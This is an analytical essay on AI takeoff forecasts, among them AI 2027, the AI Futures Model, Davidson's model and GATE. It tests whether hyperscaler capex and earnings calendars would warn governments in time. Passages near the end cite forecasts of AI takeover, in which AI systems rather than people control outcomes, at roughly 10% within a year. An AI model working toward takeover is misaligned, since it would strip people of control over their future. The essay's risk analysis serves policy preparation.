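*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, sets its takeoff in particular months, whereas Forethought's could start on any date. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly worked at OpenAI, and his group is now called the AI Futures Project.

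Eli Lifland and his co-authors on *AI 2027* considered 2027 the single most likely year for such a takeoff, but their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that they tried to get the overall course of events right and then filled in details that were each unlikely. The dates are not a current forecast, but they are still useful for testing whether the story fits the way companies buy hardware and report spending.

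### Four milestones in ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the timing in *Takeoff Forecast* by dividing the takeoff into steps between milestones and estimating how much faster AI makes software progress at each one.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Month in the scenario | Software progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times as fast |
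| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

They then guess how long each step would take human researchers working without AI: usually about 4 years for the first, 19 for the second and 95 for the third. AI shortens these times, and by more as it improves. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human work, then

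calendar time = human-only time × (1/*m* − 1/*n*) ÷ ln(*n*/*m*)

where *m* is the speed-up at the start of the step and *n* the speed-up at its end. The first step takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.40 years. The three steps come to 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, a total of just over ten months. That would put superintelligence in early January 2028, close to the December date in the story.

The inputs to the takeoff forecast are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Their simulation gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. Lifland told AXRP that changing the speed of the takeoff would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the forecast mostly explains the authors' reasoning and helped them space the milestones.

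Two of the forecast's assumptions matter for anyone watching capex. The first is that the computing power used for training does not increase. The second is that the company could run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has researchers on 5% of its computing budget, which is part of the definition of a superhuman coder. OpenBrain could free up that 5% by serving fewer customers, without ordering more chips.

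### The 2027 earnings calendar

The table again assumes that hyperscalers publish results 28 days after each quarter ends and that chips arrive six months after they are ordered. In the table, managers approve a larger budget two months after the superhuman coder arrives, or on May 1 if it arrives on March 1. The first building payments follow three months after approval.

| Report | Months covered | Milestones in those months | When the company ordered the chips delivered | Possible reaction to the takeoff |
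|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 28, 2027 | Oct–Dec 2026 | None | Apr–Jun 2026 | None |
| Apr 28, 2027 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Superhuman coder | Jul–Sep 2026 | None |
| Jul 28, 2027 | Apr–Jun 2027 | None | Oct–Dec 2026 | New guidance |
| Oct 28, 2027 | Jul–Sep 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Jan–Mar 2027 | First building payments |
| Jan 28, 2028 | Oct–Dec 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher, superintelligence | Apr–Jun 2027 | First extra chips |

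Only the October report could include payments caused by the takeoff, and it would cover just two months of them. These payments would be hard to notice because the four largest hyperscalers were already spending $210 billion a quarter in 2026. The extra chips would appear in the accounts four weeks after the end of December, when the story has already reached superintelligence.

The July guidance would give an earlier warning, five months before the end of the year, but a government that needed six months to respond would still finish in late January 2028. This timeline assumes that managers react to the superhuman coder. If they wait for the superhuman researcher in August, they approve the budget in October, make the first payments in January and report them on April 28, 2028.

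No building that OpenBrain started after the onset would be ready in time either. A site begun on May 1 would start computing in January 2028 if it were built as fast as Colossus 2, or in September 2028 if it were built as fast as Abilene.

The story passes the test in the sense that it requires only hardware OpenBrain could have had. If it were right, the accounts would look fairly ordinary until the takeoff was nearly over, so ordinary accounts in 2027 would be poor evidence against it. Most of the visible spending would come afterwards, on the robots and factories that Lifland describes as part of an "industrial explosion" in 2028.

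According to Lifland's summary, AI is already speeding up OpenBrain's software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Managers who noticed this might react earlier and order more hardware a year before the superhuman coder arrives. The extra spending could then appear in the January and April reports, but outsiders would have to distinguish it from data center spending made for other reasons.

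In the story, nobody learns about the takeoff from company accounts. OpenBrain tells the government about its AI because it wants good relations and help with security. China steals the model early in 2027, and the public hears of the danger when someone quits and leaks a memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain leads China by only a few months. The authors tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the politics believable.

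Small changes in the pace would change whether the government finishes responding before the takeoff ends. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%. A takeoff that lasts 12 months at full pace would last about 18.5 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%. In the first invented example, the government completed its response 16.5 months after the onset, which would be two months before the takeoff ends at 65% of the pace and two weeks after it ends at 75%.

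### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasts for AI 2027 with a single model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Unlike Forethought's model, it lets the company's supply of computing power grow during the takeoff. It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, AI for which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version dated this by extending METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.
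2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Along the way it becomes a "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and then superintelligence.

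The Automated Coder milestone requires slightly less capability than the superhuman coder in AI 2027, so a takeoff measured from it starts a little earlier.

An Automated Coder lets researchers set up experiments faster, but this adds little once chips are the constraint. Better research taste still helps when the number of chips is fixed, because it gets more progress out of each experiment.

The second stage is short if coding was holding research back, AI already has good research taste when the Automated Coder arrives, and that taste improves quickly. What happens next depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

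As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of AI capabilities takes 60% more research effort than the one before, and the chip supply is fixed. If better research taste makes experiments twice as productive over the same doubling, the next doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (1.6 ÷ 2). If it makes them only 28% more productive, the next doubling takes 125% as long (1.6 ÷ 1.28). If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about nine months in the first case and five and a half years in the second.

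The AI Futures Project calls the first case a "taste-only singularity" because progress accelerates without more chips or better coding. In some simulations, AI then goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company adds computing power. In the second example above, the company would need to increase its effective supply of experiments by 25% with each doubling just to keep the pace steady.

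A fizzle is much easier to see in spending data than a taste-only singularity, because the laboratory has to order hardware and wait for it before progress resumes. The same is true of a low ceiling in Forethought's model.

### How the takeoff lengths changed

The April 2025 forecast had a median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland gave two sets of chances for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. The first came from the model with his own inputs, and the second from his overall judgment:

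| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model alone | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Longer, or never | 57% | 40% |

The published figures are cumulative, at 26% and 43% for the model and 30% and 60% for Lifland. Splitting them into ranges shows that his adjustment mainly moved probability from takeoffs longer than three years to takeoffs of one to three years. His biggest reason was that AI might also automate hardware research and production, which the model leaves out. He also thought laboratories with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

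A takeoff was more likely to last over a year than under one, by his figures. Kokotajlo called the model the best available of AI research automation, but he trusted it less on how fast a takeoff would be than on when it would start. Many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

The next revision mostly changed the start date. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after new AI models completed longer coding tasks than he had expected. An earlier start leaves less time to prepare measures in advance, but it doesn't change the length of the delays in spending data.

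In August the group changed how it dated the Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and he thought the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

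The group also began to use revenue, which listed companies must publish. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so the group gave this method less weight. The method would fail altogether if a company kept its best AI for internal use. Capex enters the model less directly, through forecasts of computing power. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, noted that these inputs dated from December and that he had since come to expect more capex.

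In August, the group made two other changes that affected the length of a takeoff. One was to count the time needed to train new AI with each improved algorithm, which the group had previously left out. Forethought had identified the same gap in smooth models of a takeoff. Including training time made very fast takeoffs less likely and slowed takeoffs somewhat overall.

Halstead then adjusted his own forecast for the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI, an earlier finish line than superintelligence:

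- **A maximum length.** He gave each simulated takeoff a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal chances. This stands in for automated hardware research, which would probably rescue a stalled takeoff.
- **A minimum length.** In a quarter of the simulations he set a floor of six months, because real research has steps that have to happen in sequence and that a simple model may leave out.

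His limits make at least about a quarter of the takeoffs end within two years and at least half within five. Takeoffs can still be shorter than six months in the three-quarters of simulations where the floor does not apply. These adjustments are judgments about what the model lacks, and no data support choosing two years over three, or six months over four.

All these forecasts describe how fast a takeoff could go if nobody deliberately slowed it. A pause would lengthen the takeoff, but observers can't count on that extra time when judging whether a warning would come early enough to cause a pause.

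### The forecasts of November 2026

The August version was out of date within three months. METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, and from this the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Its forecasters' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

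The group tried several ways of projecting the new data forward:

| Method | Projected superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reported gains in labor keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

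The February date is probably too early. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates became later, because most runs that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

The group estimated that AI's speed-up of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites a similar comparison by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who matched the current speed-up with March 2027 in the scenario. Progress on other measures had been slower than in the scenario, so its dates could turn out roughly right even though the path it described was wrong.

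The update also implies a fairly short gap between the superhuman researcher and TED-AI. If the researcher arrives around July or September 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within about six months to arrive before 2028. Any extra chips that help during that gap would have to be on order by the middle of 2027.

A report on one company influenced this large revision more than anything else. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It warned that it had written the update quickly and might have made errors, and it had not settled why its model had been wrong. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

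Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a slow takeoff, was also alarmed. He runs the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. On November 16, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. A takeover, in which AI systems rather than people control what happens, is one possible result of a takeoff.

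A week earlier he had given three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026, *Driverless*) reports that he called a takeover within three years, with development at full speed, "something like a coin flip". He too thinks machine learning could suddenly accelerate, as mathematics has, though he finds the field messier and more dependent on computing power (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

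Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. If managers followed the two-month schedule used above in responding to METR's November 5 report, their new budgets could first appear in guidance on January 28, 2027. Laboratories that waited for that guidance before starting the security work would finish it between late July 2027 and late January 2028. If superintelligence arrived in mid-November 2027, work at the longer end of that range would finish too late.

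He considers it urgent to learn whether such AI is three, six or 12 months away (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Quarterly accounts are too infrequent for this, because three months and six months are only one earnings report apart.

Other researchers expect longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both still agree that a serious plan is needed. Even a 20% chance within about two years makes slow indicators a problem.

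### Spending decisions in six months, one year and three years

Forecasts of takeoff length still range from months to years, so the table shows the same spending decisions under three different lengths. All three takeoffs start on March 1, 2027, and use the delays from the earnings calendar above. Work on a new data center site is assumed to start as soon as managers approve the budget.

| Event | Date | Six months (to Aug 31, 2027) | One year (to Feb 29, 2028) | Three years (to Feb 28, 2030) |
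|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers approve a larger budget | May 1, 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| Guidance includes the budget | Jul 28, 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| Company books first building payments | Aug 1, 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| Accounts include those payments | Oct 28, 2027 | Too late | In time | In time |
| First extra chips arrive | Nov 1, 2027 | Too late | In time | In time |
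| Accounts include the chips | Jan 28, 2028 | Too late | In time | In time |
| New data center starts computing, at Abilene's pace | Sep 2028 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| New cutting-edge chip factory opens | 2031–2032 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

"In time" here means only that the event happens before the takeoff ends, not that a government could still respond to it.

In six months, managers could decide to spend more and book the first payments. Guidance would come out 34 days before the end of that period, but the public would see the payments only eight weeks after it. The company could rent existing chips sooner, but that need not raise anyone's capex, as with Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1.

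In a one-year takeoff, a company could order chips, receive them and use them for about four months. The accounts that include them would come out a month before the takeoff ends, too late to wait for another quarter's results. Payments for buildings would appear earlier, but a single quarter of them would be weak evidence. A government that needs six months to respond would have to act on the July guidance, which comes out seven months before the end.

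A three-year takeoff leaves time for ten earnings reports that could show a reaction. If observers accept the second report, on January 28, 2028, as confirmation, a six-month response starting then would finish 19 months before the takeoff ends. Managers could also see what the first extra chips had achieved and order more in further rounds, each with its own payments and guidance.

Even a three-year takeoff may end before earnings reports reveal a modest change in spending. In the earlier test of quarterly growth, a rise from 70% a year to 120% took 11 quarters of data to detect. Adding five months for the decision and booking and one for publication brings the total to 39 months, three months longer than the takeoff. Satellite images and supplier contracts could reveal the expansion sooner, particularly if the takeoff stalled and the laboratory needed several new sites to restart it.

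## Takeoffs driven by hardware investment

If a takeoff stalls until the laboratory buys more chips, further progress depends on spending. In some scenarios it depends on spending from the beginning, because better AI attracts money to buy the chips that produce still better AI. Such a takeoff can go no faster than companies can install hardware, so their accounts are much more likely to reveal it in time.

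### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in 2018 as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, output takes 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than the world has seen in modern times.

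Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a cruder version of a technology is easier to build, and a cruder version of human-level AI would affect the economy almost as much. He therefore expected weaker AI to transform the world before stronger AI arrived. He thought the best counterargument came from evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have nothing like human technology, so AI just below the human level might also have little use. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

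Even if he is right, output is a late signal. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can grow steadily for years before it is large enough to affect total output. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and doubles its contribution every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World growth is then 4% in the first year, 10% in the fourth and 37% in the seventh. World output does not complete its first four-year doubling until the seventh year, when AI's output has risen more than 100-fold. Companies would have to buy much of the hardware before it produced anything, so capex should rise before output does.

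In November 2026, Christiano himself forecast about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. That fits poorly with using output as a warning, because world output could complete a four-year doubling by November 2027 only if it grew by more than 80% in that year.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted a task as automatable only if automating it would be profitable, companies could make the necessary changes within a year, and there was enough computing power to replace the people who do it. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

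In Davidson's model, the number of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Automation feeds back into all three terms by speeding up research on software and chips and by raising output, which pays for more chips. Automating half of all tasks would raise output twofold to eightfold, depending on how much the tasks still done by humans limit total output.

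Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, rather than calculating how much they would want to spend given the returns. After that, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, a guess he based on chip sales, the time needed to build a factory and wartime growth in munitions production. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap.

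His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without help from AI | 8 |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 |

The median takeoff is shorter in the simulations than in the full model, partly because the simulations exclude cases that imply AI had already automated more of the economy than it actually had. In the middle 80% of simulations, takeoff lasts from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

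Many of the model's takeoffs would be hard to see in spending data, even though the model is built around computing power. Chip spending that doubles every three years grows only 26% a year, so it would roughly double once in a median takeoff, plus whatever faster economic growth added. In the simple estimate, rising chip spending accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in effective compute once the largest training run has reached its maximum share of chips. The simulated takeoffs that last less than a year depend heavily on giving one training run a larger share of existing chips, which does not change anyone's capex.

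The takeoff would show up in world output even later. In the median simulation results, five years before full automation, output was doubling every 8.4 years. Two years before, it was doubling every 2.4 years, and one year before, every 0.7 years. These growth rates are probably too high, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI built another model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to estimate how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment in chips, factories, data centers and research increases effective compute. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the "digital workers" that do them. Part of their output then pays for further investment.

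In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop, so it invests heavily before AI earns much. Epoch AI's announcement *GATE* (2025) reports that investment could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. If real investors behaved like this planner, capex would give excellent early warning of a takeoff.

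Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's ideal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Bringing full automation forward could therefore justify enormous spending.

Epoch AI itself called the $25 trillion figure dubious, because investors who are uncertain are more likely to expand in steps. GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, but it does not explicitly include the years a company must wait for a factory no matter how much it pays. It also assumes that AI can replace workers without robots or other extra equipment.

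Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. Initial investment barely changed when they let developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. When they added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output, which was still far above actual spending. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation and taxes or be reluctant to depart from normal behavior, but they could not identify the main reason for the gap.

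GATE's developers still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the evidence is weak because they also consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub noted that the planner's choice is not meant to represent what a market would do. GATE can help explain why spending might come before automation, but it is a poor guide to how much companies will spend.

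### How the two models have fared

With its original settings, Davidson's model put AI that can do nearly all cognitive work in 2040, according to AI Futures Project. The model was too slow because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. By December 2025, updated inputs gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings gave 2034.

Spending has also grown faster than Davidson assumed, with hyperscalers' capex growing about 70% a year and doubling every 16 months instead of every three years. The comparison is rough because capex includes buildings, while his figure covers global spending on chips.

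The boom also began earlier than Davidson's model implied. Investors in the model start rapidly increasing spending when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, but in 2023 Davidson thought the figure was less than 1%. The rise in capex therefore did not mean that AI had reached 6%.

GATE, by contrast, overestimated investment. The four hyperscalers' capital spending guidance for 2026 is about 3% of what GATE's planner would have spent in 2025.

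These results test the models' dates and spending more than their estimates of how long a takeoff would last. But when Davidson assumed that advanced AI needed much less training, the median takeoff length fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. If progress is faster partly because such AI is easier to build than he thought, the shorter estimate deserves more weight.

### Which feedback loops need new factories

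*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | New factories needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and ways of using finished models | About 3 months to train a new model | No |
| Chip technology | The performance of each chip | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough chips | No |
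| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | Yes |

Only the chip production loop has to appear in capex, because companies must pay for factories and machines before they can make more chips. The spending would show up first in chipmakers' accounts, then in hyperscalers' accounts once the chips arrived. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that China and the Gulf states could play a large part in this loop. US reporting rules would not cover many of the companies involved, so some of the spending might be hard to see from the United States.

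Chip technology is a less certain case. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it would take about a year to produce as many chips as already exist, and buyers would have to pay for them. But if each new chip did twice as much work for the same price, a company could add twice as much computing power without spending more.

Better chips could matter a great deal even if capex stayed flat. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) derive a condition for economic growth that keeps accelerating:

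0.5 × general research + production + software research + 5 × chip research > 1

Each term is the share of tasks in that field that AI has automated. Chip research has a weight of 5 because doubling the research effort has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If AI automates the same share of every field, the weights sum to 7.5, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.5, or about 13%. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the same figure. Automating 20% of chip research would be enough even without automation in the other fields.

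The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the result suggests that a little automation outside software could have large effects within a few years.

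The same loop can operate inside one company, whose revenue pays for more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues say this is obviously already happening, though they expect the economy-wide loop to be slower. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9%.

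On those numbers, the software loop was about 60% as strong as it needed to be, and investment in chips and data would have had to supply the rest. The estimate dates from September 2026, when the gain was already rising but METR had not yet reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

### Five doublings in five years

Suppose a takeoff lasts from January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2031, and the four hyperscalers' quarterly capex doubles every year from about $215 billion in the last quarter of 2026, the middle of the range their guidance implies. The table uses the same 28-day publication delay as before and compares a six-month response with one that takes 22 months, like New York's RAISE Act.

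| Quarter | Capex | Published | Time until the takeoff ends | Left after a 6-month response | Left after a 22-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2027 | $430 billion | Jan 28, 2028 | 47 months | 41 months | 25 months |
| Q4 2028 | $860 billion | Jan 28, 2029 | 35 months | 29 months | 13 months |
| Q4 2029 | $1.7 trillion | Jan 28, 2030 | 23 months | 17 months | 1 month |
| Q4 2030 | $3.4 trillion | Jan 28, 2031 | 11 months | 5 months | Too late |
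| Q4 2031 | $6.9 trillion | Jan 28, 2032 | Already over | Too late | Too late |

A government could ignore the first two doublings, act on the third and still have barely enough time to pass an ordinary law. Reporting every six months would make little difference on this timescale.

It is easier to see that spending has doubled than to recognize a takeoff. The earlier test of quarterly growth never detected a rise from 70% to 100% a year, but the result depends on what observers expect. If they accept Fitzgerald's forecast of about $1 trillion for 2027, they expect growth of about 6% a quarter, while annual doubling means 19%. If they treat the forecast as exact, the difference would pass the same test after two quarters, on July 28, 2027. That leaves 53 months, but observers would still have to rule out higher prices and stronger customer demand as causes.

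The later doublings would be much harder to explain as an ordinary boom. By the end of 2031, the hyperscalers would be spending at a rate of $27.5 trillion a year, which is about a quarter of world output in 2025 and slightly more than GATE's planner spends.

Spending on that scale would require many new chip factories, each of which takes four to five years to build. Chipmakers would have to start the factories for the last two doublings before the hyperscalers had reported the first one, so the chipmakers' capex could give an earlier warning. If they started too late, much of the hyperscalers' extra money would go into higher chip prices, and the takeoff would probably slow.

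### How AI could shorten the warning

The example assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. As AI improves, it could design data centers and factories more efficiently, and robots could build them faster. Epoch AI calls these possibilities very speculative. But Davidson expects AI to raise the output of existing chip factories or speed up the construction of new ones years before it can do all cognitive work. AI Futures Project says even one year might be enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference.

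If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, five doublings would take 33 months instead of 60, and the last two together would take only seven. The first doubling would still appear in the accounts on January 28, 2028, but the takeoff would end 20 months after that instead of 47, so a 22-month response would be too late.

The upper limit on how fast factories could multiply is unclear. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number within days, so physical computing systems can in principle reproduce very quickly. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, though, and chips that can may take longer to make.

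A software takeoff could also begin partway through a slow hardware one. Suppose spending follows the five-year path until January 1, 2029, when AI takes over software research and the rest of the takeoff needs no new hardware. The next table shows how much time would remain in the takeoff after each report.

| Report | Hardware takeoff continues to the end of 2031 | Software phase lasts 12 months | Software phase lasts 4 months |
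|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, Jan 28, 2028 | 47 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| Second doubling, Jan 28, 2029 | 35 months | 11 months | 3 months |
| Third doubling, Jan 28, 2030 | 23 months | Too late | Too late |

A government that mistook the first doubling for an ordinary boom and waited for the second would have between 3 and 11 months left instead of the 35 it expected. The hardware boom would also speed up the software phase. At the median settings in Forethought's model, quadrupling the chips for both AI researchers and experiments makes software progress about 2.3 times as fast.

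GATE can't represent this danger realistically. Potlogea and Ho say that in the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy also grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at most work that customers pay for. AI research would then accelerate without the growth in revenue that pays for new hardware.

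The software takeoff could also come first. In one scenario in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, it stalls after raising effective compute about 1,000-fold, and slower hardware-driven progress follows. Spending data might not reveal the first phase at all but could still give years of warning about the second. In another scenario, the software phase goes much further and produces technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips. Hardware-driven progress then begins before the software phase has noticeably slowed, so today's construction times would greatly overstate the time left to act.
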